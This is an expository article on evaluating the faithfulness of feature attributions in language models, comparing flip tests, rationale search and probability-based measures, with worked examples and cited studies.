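# How to measure the faithfulness of feature attributions in language models with large output spaces

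## What are feature attributions, and what makes one faithful?

A feature attribution scores how much each token of a language model's input contributes to a particular output. (Tokens are the units of text the model processes, such as short words, pieces of longer words and punctuation marks.) Developers use attributions to debug models and to check whether an output depends on something it shouldn't, such as a pronoun in a job application. Both uses require faithful attributions, meaning that the scores match how much the output actually depends on each token. Faithfulness is hard to check for any neural network. Researchers developed most of the usual checks on classifiers, which assign a text to one of a few labels, but a model that writes text has far more possible outputs.

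### From a prompt to a text

Most current language models are autoregressive: they produce a text one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the tokens before it. The network passes the prompt through a stack of layers and arrives at a hidden state $h$, a vector of numbers that summarises the context at the last position. The output layer $W$ holds one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe the next step as a product of the two: token $v$ gets the score $\ell_v = h^{\top} W_v$, known as its logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns all the logits together into probabilities that add up to 1:

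$$p(v \mid x) = \frac{e^{\ell_v}}{\sum_{u \in \mathcal{V}} e^{\ell_u}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$. A token's probability can therefore fall because its own logit went down or because another token's logit went up.

A decoding rule then selects one token, either the most probable or a random draw from the distribution. The program appends that token to the prompt and runs the network again. The tokens written so far, the generated prefix, thus become part of the input for the next one. For an output text $y$ of $T$ tokens, the probability of the whole is the product of the steps:

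$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the generated prefix at step $t$. If the first token of a two-token answer has probability 0.6, and the second has probability 0.5 once the first is in place, the answer has probability 0.3.

A sentiment classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative has two possible outputs. GPT-2, a 2019 model still used in attribution experiments, has 50,257 possible outputs at each step, one for each token in its vocabulary. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) mainly tests Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which have vocabularies of 32,768 and 128,256 tokens. A vocabulary of size $V$ allows $V^T$ texts of $T$ tokens, or about $10^{102}$ for a twenty-token answer from Llama. Nearly all of these texts are gibberish,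 but softmax gives every one a probability above zero.

A classifier's decision needs only one attribution, but Zhao and Shan (2024) point out in *ReAGent* that a generated text needs a separate one at every position, because each token comes from its own distribution. The token being explained at a given position is called the target token.

### Where the scores come from

In one of Zhao and Shan's test prompts, the narrator arrives in Tennessee, checks into a hotel and watches a film. An unrelated sentence about a call with the narrator's husband follows, and the prompt breaks off just after a mention of staying in a favourite city. GPT-2 continues with "Nashville", and we want to know which words of the prompt led it to do so.

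Gradient methods take the derivative of the target's logit (or probability) with respect to each input token's vector: how much would the output move if this vector moved a little? The computation is cheap, but a derivative describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable case in which it fails. The function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and is flat from there on. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit for an output that it alone raised from 0 to 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$ (for text, usually vectors of zeros) to the actual input:

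$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores then sum exactly to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference in output between input and baseline.

Occlusion methods remove or replace a token, run the model again without computing gradients, and use the drop in the target's logit or probability as the token's score. Zhao and Shan's ReAGent is a related method. It repeatedly replaces a random subset of the prompt's tokens with predictions from a second language model, RoBERTa, and raises a token's score when replacements that include it make the target less likely.

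Attention methods use attention weights, which the model computes anyway, as importance scores, either averaging them over layers or taking them from the last layer. Nearly all of these models are transformers, which mix information from different positions at each layer, and the attention weights set the proportions of the mix. Huang and Chan caution that a token's weight does not necessarily reflect its contribution to the output.

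Surrogate methods approximate the model's behaviour with a simpler model. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's output on each, and trains a linear model to reproduce those outputs. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution scores. SHAP scores each token by its Shapley value, a concept from game theory. This is the token's average effect on the output when tokens are added to the input one by one, taken over all possible orders. The computation needed for exact Shapley values grows exponentially with the number of tokens (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Transparent AI*), so in practice SHAP estimates them.

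These methods often give different answers about the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction was below 0.5. Noise and approximation explain only some of this disagreement. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$, where the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ stays smaller than $x_2$ as the inputs move in a straight line from the baseline. The Shapley calculation gives each variable one half. Occlusion gives each a full 1, because setting either to zero reduces the output to zero. All three calculations are correct, but they measure different things, and the question "how much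 did this input contribute?" is too vague to determine which one to use.

### Faithful is not the same as convincing

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the model's prediction. An explanation can have either one without the other, so the attribution that makes the most sense to a reader may not be faithful. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2022) gives two extreme examples. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. The other example is a list of the words people say they would have relied on themselves, which would be entirely plausible but have no connection to the model.

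In the Tennessee example, ReAGent's scores highlight "Tennessee" and "city". Integrated gradients also highlights "Tennessee" but gives some credit to the sentence about the call. Zhao and Shan count this in ReAGent's favour. Most readers would agree without knowing anything about GPT-2, so this is a judgement of plausibility. The one piece of evidence about faithfulness is that the model answers "Nashville" with or without the sentence about the call, so that sentence does not determine the top token. It may still have shifted the probability of "Nashville", in which case a small score for it would be correct.

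Confusing plausibility with faithfulness can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes gives the model's actual reasons. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to show that judge. Lyu and colleagues describe an actual experiment in which Pruthi and colleagues trained a model to put very little attention on "he" and "she" while its predictions still depended on gender. Anyone who read the attention weights as an attribution would have wrongly concluded that the model was unbiased.

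Showing that people work better with the explanations doesn't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlighted tokens had nothing to do with any prediction. Their rules for evaluation therefore exclude human judgements of the explanation's quality. They also exclude human-supplied correct answers, because a faithful method has to explain the model's mistakes as well as its successes.

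In the same paper, Jacovi and Goldberg object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An attribution compresses a complicated computation into one number per token, so it loses information and will be wrong for some inputs. Critics can therefore find a counterexample to any method. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use. They left the scale for others to develop.

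Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs define faithfulness relative to a stated set of changes to the input and a stated tolerance $\xi$. The attribution scores must predict how far each change will move the target's logit, with an error no larger than $\xi$. The model's training must also have covered inputs changed in this way. This last condition favours the model the company is presenting, which is trained to fill in masked tokens, and most language models in use would fail it. The rest of the definition is still useful, because evaluators using it must state which changes count and how much error is acceptable.

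### Why the tests change the input

Researchers cannot check an attribution against a list of the features' true contributions, because no such list exists for a working language model. People cannot write one, since anybody who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the attribution, as Jacovi and Goldberg remark. Researchers can instead build a task in which they know what the model must rely on. In one design that Lyu and colleagues describe, experimenters give film reviews random labels, then change every article to "the" in the reviews with one label and to "a" in the others. A model that beats chance on this data must be using the articles, so a faithful attribution has to point to them. Lyu and colleagues treat such tests as a sanity check, because success on an artificial task does not guarantee success on a natural one.

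Sundararajan and colleagues gave up on experiments for a related reason. When a test went badly, they could not tell whether the fault lay with the attribution method, the model, or the altered data used in the test. They turned instead to axioms, which are properties that any reasonable method should have. Axioms can rule out a method, but they don't always settle which of the remaining methods to use. The Shapley calculation, for example, also satisfies the main axioms but splits the credit for $\min(x_1, x_2)$ differently.

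Most researchers fall back on the erasure argument, which holds that changing a token should change the output if the token matters to it and make little difference otherwise. For example, an attribution that ranks "Tennessee" first for the output "Nashville" implies that removing "Tennessee" will make "Nashville" less likely, which anyone can check by running the model. This test needs no human opinion or correct answer. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) finds that definitions of faithfulness for feature attributions differ in their details but broadly come down to the change in a model's output when one perturbs the inputs that the explanation marks as important.

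The argument assumes that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg state but do not endorse. Language is often redundant. In Lyu and colleagues' example, "This movie is great. I love it.", deleting "great" may hardly affect a classifier's prediction because "love" is enough by itself, and vice versa. Erasing one word at a time could therefore make both words look unimportant. Lyu and colleagues also raise a deeper worry, that erasure tests treat one family of attribution methods, occlusion, as the standard of truth for all the others. This favors methods that themselves work by altering the input. ReAGent did better than seven established methods in Zhao and Shan's perturbation tests, and some of its lead may come from its similarity to the tests. The objection is fair, but it matters less to a user who wants to know what would happen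 if the input were different.

Turning the erasure argument into a metric requires choosing what to perturb, how to perturb it, and what to measure in the output.

An evaluator might perturb the few highest-scored tokens, perturb the lowest-scored ones, or perturb each token with a probability that depends on its score. For generated text, the evaluator must also decide whether to keep the generated prefix fixed.

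Researchers can perturb a word by deleting it or by replacing it with a mask symbol, a vector of zeros, or another word. The cruder methods can produce an off-distribution input, meaning text unlike the model's training data, and the output may then change merely because the sentence is broken.

After perturbing the input, an evaluator can simply check whether the top prediction changed, as a flip test does. The evaluator can also measure the target's logit or probability, or the distance between the full output distributions before and after the perturbation. When the output is a whole text, the evaluator can recompute the original text's probability under the perturbed prompt, or have the model generate a new text and compare it with the original.

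The choice of reading makes little difference for a classifier with two labels, because the probability of "positive" determines the probability of "negative", and the top label changes exactly when the probability of "positive" crosses one half. With Llama's vocabulary, the probability of "Nashville" doesn't determine how the remaining probability is divided among the other 128,255 tokens, and there is no fixed value at which "Nashville" stops being the top token.

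## Why does a changed prediction say so little when there are many possible outputs?

The simplest way to apply the erasure argument is a flip test, which removes the tokens that an attribution ranks highest and records only whether the model's top prediction changes. Researchers developed flip tests for classifiers, where a new label usually means that the input has lost something important. But a language model's top next-token prediction can stay the same when the most important word in the prompt is removed, or change when a trivial one is.

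### Two tests from text classification

Let $\hat{y}(x)$ be the model's top prediction for the input $x$, and let $x \setminus R_k$ be the same input without its $k$ highest-scored tokens. The quicker of the two standard tests removes only the top-ranked token and counts how often the prediction changes over $N$ inputs:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}(x^{(i)} \setminus R_1) \neq \hat{y}(x^{(i)})\big]$$

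The bracket counts as 1 if the two predictions differ and 0 if they agree, so a higher rate is better. The other test goes on removing tokens in order of their scores until the prediction changes, and reports the fraction of the $n$ tokens that had to go:

$$\text{flip fraction} = \min\Big\{\frac{k}{n} : \hat{y}(x \setminus R_k) \neq \hat{y}(x)\Big\}$$

Here lower is better. If the fourth removal from a 40-token input changes the prediction, the score is 0.1.

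Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, credit the flip rate to Chrysostomou and Aletras and the flip fraction to a 2019 paper by Serrano and Smith. But Nguyen (2018) had already used the fraction, under the name "switching point", in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*. Before that, Arras and colleagues had deleted highly ranked words and measured the classifier's accuracy, which required the correct label of every document. Nguyen didn't need correct labels, because words were ranked by their support for whatever label the classifier had predicted, right or wrong.

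Nguyen's results show that the test works when there are two labels. One of the classifiers was a logistic regression, whose weights directly give each word's contribution, so Nguyen knew the correct ranking. On film reviews, deleting words in the correct order changed the prediction after 4.5% of the words on average, against 65.9% for a random order. With the order given by the surrogate method LIME, the figure was 17.5% when LIME built its linear model from 500 altered copies of the review and 4.7% when it used 5,000. The test thus ranked the correct order first, the random order last, and the more accurate version of LIME above the less accurate one.

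Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, applied the idea to classifiers with five or ten labels. They set attention weights to zero instead of deleting words, and rescaled the remaining weights to add up to 1. The ideal test would compare the set of removals that the attention ranking needs to change the label with the smallest set that changes it. There were too many possible sets to search, so they compared attention with other rankings. Ranking by gradient often changed the label after fewer removals. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking beat the attention ranking on at least 1.6 times as many documents as it lost. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention weights are a poor guide to which parts of the input drive a decision.

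The labels in these experiments were hard to change. In 84% to 90% of the test documents, depending on the dataset, the label stayed the same both when the experimenters removed the sentence with the most attention and when they removed a random one. Serrano and Smith suggest that a document often contains several sentences that would each be enough to label it, as in a question about sport. Flips were informative because the labels were hard to change. Serrano and Smith doubted that flips would be as informative in language modelling or translation, where "almost anything might flip the decision", and called them "likely too coarse a signal" for such tasks.

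### The smallest context that still gives the same token

Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, nevertheless brought the top-prediction criterion to language models, and turned it round. They look for the smallest part of the context that leads the model to the same top prediction as the whole:

$$\min_{S} |S| \quad \text{such that} \quad \arg\max_{v}\, p(v \mid x_S) = y$$

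$S$ is a set of positions in the context, $x_S$ contains only the tokens at those positions, and $y$ is the token that the model predicts from the full context. One example is a sentence about the Supreme Court rejecting a challenge to the constitutionality of the death penalty. GPT-2 can predict "constitutionality" from only "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the", so "on Tuesday" isn't necessary for the prediction.

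A context of 36 tokens has about 69 billion subsets, so Vafa and colleagues approximate the answer with an algorithm called greedy rationalization. It starts with an empty set, tries each context token in turn, adds the one that makes the target most probable, and repeats this until the target is the top prediction. In their example, the target is "bark" and the set already contains "dogs". Adding "loud" gives "bark" a probability of 0.41, adding "hungry" gives 0.13, and adding "and" gives 0.03, so the algorithm adds "loud". It uses probabilities to choose each token and the top prediction only to decide when to stop. If it could only check whether the top prediction changed, it would have no basis for choosing "loud" over "and" unless adding "loud" happened to make "bark" the top prediction.

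The method also needs a model that can handle gaps in its input. Ordinary GPT-2 can't. If its only input is a "the" somewhere after the first position, its top prediction is another "the". Vafa and colleagues therefore fine-tune the model on texts with randomly dropped words. Zhao and Shan object that the resulting rationale may explain the fine-tuned model rather than the original. They also point out that greedy rationalization identifies which tokens belong to the rationale but doesn't measure how much each one matters.

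To test the algorithm, Vafa and colleagues built a dataset that Zhao and Shan later reused for ReAGent. It places related word pairs from fifteen categories, such as countries and their capitals, in template stories. In one story, the narrator lands in Japan, a bracketed remark mentions a terrifying dream about a grandmother, and the text stops just before the capital's name. GPT-2 predicts "Tokyo". The bracketed remark is a distractor, so a good rationale should contain "Japan" and nothing from the brackets.

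For comparison, Vafa and colleagues scored tokens with each of six gradient and attention methods, then added them in order of score until the original prediction came back. Nearly every rationale from every method included the right earlier word, but the rationales differed in length. Greedy rationalization needed 7.1 tokens on average, compared with 14.5 for averaged attention and 28.1 for integrated gradients. On 40 examples small enough for an exhaustive search, the greedy rationales were 1.2 times as long as the shortest possible ones. 43% of the greedy rationales contained no distractor token, compared with at most 13% for any other method.

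Some of that lead comes from the criterion. Greedy rationalization directly optimizes what the comparison measures, and a rationale of 28 tokens is likely to include a distractor simply because it is long. A second experiment used passages from Lambada, a collection of stories in which readers need the wider context to guess the last word. The first five tokens selected by averaged attention agreed better with the words people chose than the greedy method's first five did. But averaged attention needed 48.7 tokens on average to restore the top prediction, while the greedy method needed 17.9. Agreement with people is evidence only of plausibility. Still, we cannot tell from a rationale's length whether the last thirty tokens supplied something essential or merely moved the target above another token that had been slightly more probable.

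Vafa and colleagues used a flip test to check that the bracketed remark was a distractor, keeping a story only if GPT-2 predicted the same word with and without it. The remark could still have changed the probability of "Tokyo" a lot without changing the top token, in which case an attribution that gave the remark some credit would be right.

### What a flip depends on

Softmax keeps tokens in the order of their logits, so the top token is simply the one with the highest logit. Let $y$ be the top token for the original prompt, and define its margin over the best rival as

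$$m(x) = \ell_y(x) - \max_{u \neq y} \ell_u(x) = \ln \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\max_{u \neq y} p(u \mid x)}$$

The margin starts positive, and the prediction flips if a perturbation makes it negative. A flip test records only the sign of the margin after the perturbation, not its size.

Two invented cases, with invented probabilities, show what a changed prediction leaves out. Case A uses the story about the flight to Japan, and the perturbation deletes "Japan". In Case B, the prompt ends "By the time we reached the hut we were all very", and the perturbation deletes "very".

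| Case | Next token | Full prompt | Word deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: delete "Japan" | Tokyo | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| | Kyoto | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| | Paris | 0.001 | 0.15 |
| | all others together | 0.059 | 0.47 |
| B: delete "very" | tired | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| | sleepy | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| | all others together | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The last row of each case stands for many tokens, each below 0.05 in Case A and below 0.20 in Case B.

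In Case A, the probability of "Tokyo" falls by 0.55. The model has plainly lost information about the country, since "Paris" is now 150 times as likely as before. But the margin for "Tokyo" only shrinks from $\ln(0.90/0.04) \approx 3.1$ to $\ln(0.35/0.15) \approx 0.85$. It stays above zero, so the flip test records no effect. In Case B, the probability of "tired" falls by only 0.01, but the margin goes from about 0.05 to about −0.05, so the test records a flip. The test therefore fails an attribution that ranks "Japan" first in its prompt and passes one that ranks "very" first in the other. Anyone who used flips to compare the two words would wrongly conclude that "very" is more important than "Japan".

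A classifier with two labels could not produce Case A, because its prediction flips when the top label's probability falls below one half. With $k$ possible outputs, the top one can stay on top with a probability only slightly above $1/k$. In a five-label classifier, the top label can therefore lose almost 0.8 in probability without a flip. With Llama's vocabulary, $1/k$ is below one in a hundred thousand, so in principle a target can lose nearly all its probability and still lead. No real model spreads its predictions that evenly, but a leading token with a probability of 0.35, or 0.21 as in Case B, is not unusual.

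Close calls like Case B can occur with any number of labels. In a classifier with well-separated labels, they arise mostly on ambiguous inputs. In a language model, they arise whenever a sentence could reasonably continue in several ways, which is very common in ordinary prose. Serrano and Smith were worried about these cases when they wrote that almost anything might flip the prediction. The opposite problem occurs elsewhere in the same texts, because almost nothing flips the prediction when the model gives one token a very high probability.

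### Ties and accidental flips

Many tokens in a generated text are close to certain, such as the second half of a surname, a closing bracket, or the "of" in "in spite of". Deleting any one word of the prompt is unlikely to change them. The flip rate is then 0 whichever word an attribution ranks first, so it doesn't distinguish good attributions from bad ones. Classifiers already have this problem. Chan and colleagues cite results in which removing the top-ranked token flipped at most 14% of predictions, even with recent attribution methods, so at least 86% of the attributions received the same failing score. If two methods each flip no more than 14%, they both fail on at least 72% of the inputs, and only the remaining inputs can show a difference between them.

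Averaging over many inputs helps only partly. Suppose one method flips 14% of predictions and another flips 12%. With a thousand inputs for each, the standard error of the difference is about 1.5 percentage points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. More inputs would reduce the noise, but the average would still leave out every case like Case A and include every case like Case B, so it would mostly measure how well an attribution method does at positions where the model was undecided.

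The flip fraction avoids most ties because deletion continues until the label changes, but it also depends on the model's confidence. For a neural network on the film reviews, Nguyen found rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.93 between the confidence of a prediction and the share of words that had to be deleted under each attribution method before the label changed. A late flip may thus mean that the attribution was poor, or only that the model was confident. Comparing several methods on the same inputs can still be fair, because every method is tested on the same predictions. Comparing scores between models, tasks or positions in a text is riskier. Using probabilities doesn't automatically solve this, since Nguyen found that the average fall in the predicted label's probability as words were deleted tracked confidence about as closely.

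When many words are deleted, the model's default answer also affects whether the prediction changes. Chan and colleagues note that a prediction is less likely to flip if the classifier gives the same label to an empty input. For example, a classifier that labels empty text "positive" may keep labeling a good review positive until every word is gone, however well the attribution ranked the words. When the prediction never flips, Chan and colleagues assign the worst possible score, 1, while Serrano and Smith exclude the case. Language models probably have the same problem with very common tokens, such as "the" or a comma, which they may predict from hardly any context.

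At the undecided positions, many of the flips don't change the meaning. "Tired" and "sleepy" are near-synonyms, and a vocabulary also contains the same word with and without a capital letter, in British and American spelling, and numbers both as words and as digits. The designers of a classifier choose labels that differ in ways they care about, but nobody chose the tokens of a vocabulary that way. Whether a flip between variants matters depends on the question. A change from "colour" to "color" matters to someone asking why the model used the British spelling, but not to someone asking why it mentioned a colour at all.

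A looser criterion removes some accidental flips but misses more real changes. While computing its scores, Zhao and Shan's ReAGent repeatedly checks them by replacing the 70% of prompt tokens that currently look least important. It accepts the scores if the target is still among the model's three most probable tokens, rather than requiring it to be first. Under this rule, Case B no longer counts as a flip, because "tired" only drops to second place. But a confident prediction becomes even harder to flip, so the change in Case A still goes undetected and the number of ties grows.

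Finally, a flip test gives the same result whatever the new prediction is. Suppose deleting "Japan" did change the prediction from "Tokyo". If the new prediction were "Paris", the model would still be predicting a capital but would have lost the country. If it were "Kyoto", the model would still have the country, perhaps from another clue. If it were "the", the deletion might only have broken the sentence's grammar. These outcomes support different accounts of what "Japan" contributed, but each counts as one flip. A stricter test specifies an alternative output, called a foil, in advance and checks whether a fluent rewrite of the prompt can make the model predict it.

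### Whole texts almost always change

To explain a whole answer, an evaluator could extend the flip test by perturbing the prompt, generating again, and checking whether the new text matches the old one exactly. This requires greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, because a model that samples its tokens at random may write a different text even when the prompt is unchanged.

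Suppose that removing some word gives each token of the answer an independent 2% chance of coming out differently. The chance that a 100-token answer differs somewhere is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$$

If each token has a 2% chance of changing when all the tokens before it have stayed the same, the chance that the answer changes at all is 33% for 20 tokens and over 99.99% for 500. This calculation doesn't require tokens to change independently. One changed token becomes part of the generated prefix and can alter everything after it, but by then the texts already differ.

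When nearly every perturbation changes the text somewhere, a flip test on the whole text does not distinguish important words from unimportant ones, even if the model was confident about most of the individual tokens. Suppose deleting an unimportant word has a 2% chance of changing each token, and deleting an important one has a 10% chance. The effect per token is five times as large, but over 100 tokens the chances of at least one change are 87% and 99.997%. If the chance for the unimportant word is 5% per token, the comparison is between 99.4% and 99.997%, a difference too small to detect in any experiment of realistic size.

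### The same argument about explanations in words

In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument about free-text explanations, in which a language model gives reasons for its answer in ordinary sentences. They start from the Counterfactual Test of Atanasova and colleagues, which inserts a word into the input. If the model's answer changes, the word must have mattered, so a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention it. The score is the share of changed answers whose explanation omits the word.

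Siegel and colleagues find two faults with this. A model that repeats the entire input as its explanation gets a perfect score, because it never leaves anything out. And the test treats impact as all or nothing: an insertion that moves an answer's probability from 49% to 51% counts as relevant, and one that moves it from 1% to 49% does not. Their replacement measures impact by the total variation distance between the model's answer distributions before and after the insertion,

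$$\mathrm{TVD}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{v} |P(v) - Q(v)|$$

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The faithfulness score is the correlation, over many insertions, between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. A high score requires the model to mention the words that mattered and to leave out those that didn't.

In one of their examples, four horses pull a carriage and the model has to judge the claim that the horses are scrawny. It answers "neutral" with a probability of 75%. Inserting "joyous" before "horses" lowers the probability of "neutral" to 4.9% and raises that of "contradiction" from 23.6% to 94.4%, a distance of 0.70 between the two distributions. The explanation mentions that the horses are joyous, and both tests count this in its favour. In another example, inserting "gloriously" shifts the distribution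 by 0.21, but "contradiction" remains the most likely answer. The explanation mentions the word, but the original test discards the example because the answer didn't change, even though the probabilities clearly did.

The experiments used three sizes of Llama 2 on three tasks. Each prompt contained twenty worked examples with explanations. Siegel and colleagues inserted random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs, and had a chat model discard the 80% of insertions that made least sense. These are the results for the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, when it answered first and explained afterwards:

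| Task | Possible answers | Changed answers whose explanation omits the word | Correlation of impact and mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (e-SNLI) | 3 | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| Common-sense questions (ECQA) | 5 | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| Which of two sentences defies common sense? (ComVE) | 2 | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The explanations for the common-sense questions are the most faithful of the three by the flip-based score, but the least faithful by the correlation, and barely better than chance. Siegel and colleagues trace the disagreement to the length of these explanations. They tend to repeat large parts of the question, so they mention most inserted words whether or not the words had any effect.

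That reversal is strong evidence for the first objection, about explanations that mention everything. It is weaker evidence for the second, because the new score replaces both flips with distances and a count of omissions with a correlation, and the reversal comes mainly from the correlation. Siegel and colleagues also tried a different distance and a different correlation coefficient, with broadly similar results, but neither variant keeps the flips while replacing the count with a correlation. The case for graded impact therefore rests more on the reasoning about 49% and 51% than on these numbers. That reasoning is sound, and it already applies to models with two to five possible answers.

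It also applies directly to attributions. The distance between the two distributions is at least 0.56 in Case A, and it is 0.01 in Case B if the other tokens keep their probabilities, so "Japan" scores far higher than "very". Recent tests on decoder-only models have moved toward this approach. Huang and Chan compare next-token distributions over the whole vocabulary instead of counting flips.

### When a flip is the right thing to record

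Flips are useful because they show a change in what the model does, which is often what the user needs to know. If a model sorts job applications into "invite" and "reject", an applicant will care whether deleting a pronoun changes the decision, and may care less about a shift in probability from 0.95 to 0.80 that doesn't change it. Someone auditing thousands of applications should still look at such shifts, because they will change the decision for other applicants who are closer to the threshold.

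The top prediction also doesn't depend on the temperature, the number by which the program divides all the logits before the softmax. Lowering the temperature widens the differences between probabilities and raising it shrinks them, so the fall of 0.55 in Case A would be different at another temperature. The result of a flip test would be the same, because temperature doesn't change the order of the tokens.

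Vafa and colleagues give another reason to require the same top prediction. A softer version of their criterion drops this requirement and looks for the set $S$ that minimises $\lambda|S| - \log p(y \mid x_S)$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty for each extra token. They note that in classification this version sometimes returns an empty rationale, because the model already finds the target fairly probable without any input and adding tokens doesn't raise that probability enough to offset the penalty. An empty rationale explains nothing, and the stricter criterion rules it out unless the model would make the same prediction without any input.

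The most practical reason to use a flip test is limited access to the model. Nguyen wanted a measure that works when the evaluator sees only the predicted label, and some commercial models still show users only text. A flip test may then be the only option, even though flip tests came last when Chan and colleagues checked how well six measures distinguish real attributions from random scores. The flip rate takes one extra run of the model per input, while the flip fraction took an average of 39 in their experiments and 79 on long film reviews.

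A changed prediction is most informative when the question has few possible answers and the evaluator fixes them in advance. Siegel and colleagues did this by recording only the probabilities of the tokens that stood for answers, so the language model acted as a classifier with two, three or five outputs. An evaluator who sees only text can do something similar by asking for one of a few listed answers and treating spelling variants as the same answer. Sampling many times and counting how often each answer appears also recovers some of the missing detail. With a hundred samples, the standard error for a probability of 0.35 is about 0.05, which is small enough to distinguish 0.90 from 0.35 but not 0.21 from 0.20.

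## Should a test track one token's probability or the whole distribution?

Evaluators who can read a model's probabilities can measure how much a perturbation changes its output even when the top prediction stays the same. However, the effect of the same deletion can look large on one measure and negligible on another.

### Logit, log-probability and probability

Softmax divides by a sum over the whole vocabulary, so the target's log-probability is its logit minus a term that is the same for every token:

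$$\ln p(y \mid x) = \ell_y(x) - \ln \sum_{u \in \mathcal{V}} e^{\ell_u(x)}$$

With respect to the vector $x_i$ of one input token, the gradient of the last term works out as an average of all the logits' gradients, in which each token counts in proportion to its probability. With $p_y$ short for $p(y \mid x)$, this gives

$$\nabla_{x_i} \ln p_y = \nabla_{x_i} \ell_y - \sum_{u \in \mathcal{V}} p_u \nabla_{x_i} \ell_u, \qquad \nabla_{x_i}\, p_y = p_y \, \nabla_{x_i} \ln p_y$$

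Suppose an input token raises every logit by 3. The target's log-probability and probability don't change, because all the logits rise equally. An attribution computed from the target's logit would still give the input token a lot of credit, although it has no effect on what the model predicts.

This weakness can be arbitrarily severe. According to *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020), adding the same function of the input to every logit can change the logits' gradients arbitrarily without changing the model's loss or the gradients of the loss. For linear models, Wang and Wang (2022) show in *Why Not Other Classes?* that adding a constant $\delta$ to the weight of feature $i$ in every class changes the feature's score for each class by $\delta x_i$ but doesn't change any prediction. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax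 Scores* (2023) gives the example of an image classifier whose logits were modified to depend strongly on one corner of a late layer, without changing its output probabilities.

Perturbation tests that use the logit have the same problem. In Case A, the probability of "Tokyo" fell from 0.90 to 0.35 without "Japan", but its logit could have stayed the same or risen if the other logits rose more.

Even in a model whose logits nobody has altered, some features support several outputs at once. Wang and Wang show this with a photograph of a black-footed albatross. Their classifier gave the albatross a probability of 0.221 and a similar bird, the northern fulmar, 0.731. They scored regions of the photograph with a gradient method called GradCAM and blurred the regions with negative scores for "albatross", which should have made "albatross" more likely. When the scores came from the albatross logit,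 the probability of "albatross" fell to 0.013, because most of the bird's body supported both species. It rose to 0.835 when the scores came from a contrast between classes.

The contrast they used is the gradient of the probability in another form:

$$\nabla p_y = p_y (1 - p_y) \Big( \nabla \ell_y - \sum_{u \neq y} \alpha_u \nabla \ell_u \Big), \qquad \alpha_u = \frac{p_u}{1 - p_y}$$

The weights $\alpha_u$ add up to 1, and the strongest rivals get the largest weights. In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (2025), Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge repeated the experiments with their own code. On nine image classifiers, they made tiny changes to the pixels in the direction each attribution indicated. Changes along the logit's gradient raised the logit, while changes along the weighted contrast raised the probability and the accuracy. In bird photographs with at least two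 likely species, they also kept only the regions that GradCAM scored as positive for the second most likely one. That species' share of the top two species' combined probability rose from 0.288 to 0.461 with scores from the logit, and to 0.759 with the weighted contrast. The algebra also applies to language models, but the size of the effect may not carry over, because these image classifiers have far fewer outputs.

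The choice between probability and log-probability matters less on a single prompt than when evaluators average over prompts or compare positions in a text. On a single prompt, both fall whenever the target becomes less likely, so they rank a set of deletions in the same order. Their gradients also give the input tokens the same relative scores, because they differ only by a factor of $p_y$, which is the same for every token in the prompt. (Integrated gradients is an exception, since $p_y$ changes along the path from the baseline.) The table adds a third quantity, the log-odds $\ln \frac{p_y}{1-p_y}$, whose gradient is the bracketed term in Wang and Wang's formula.

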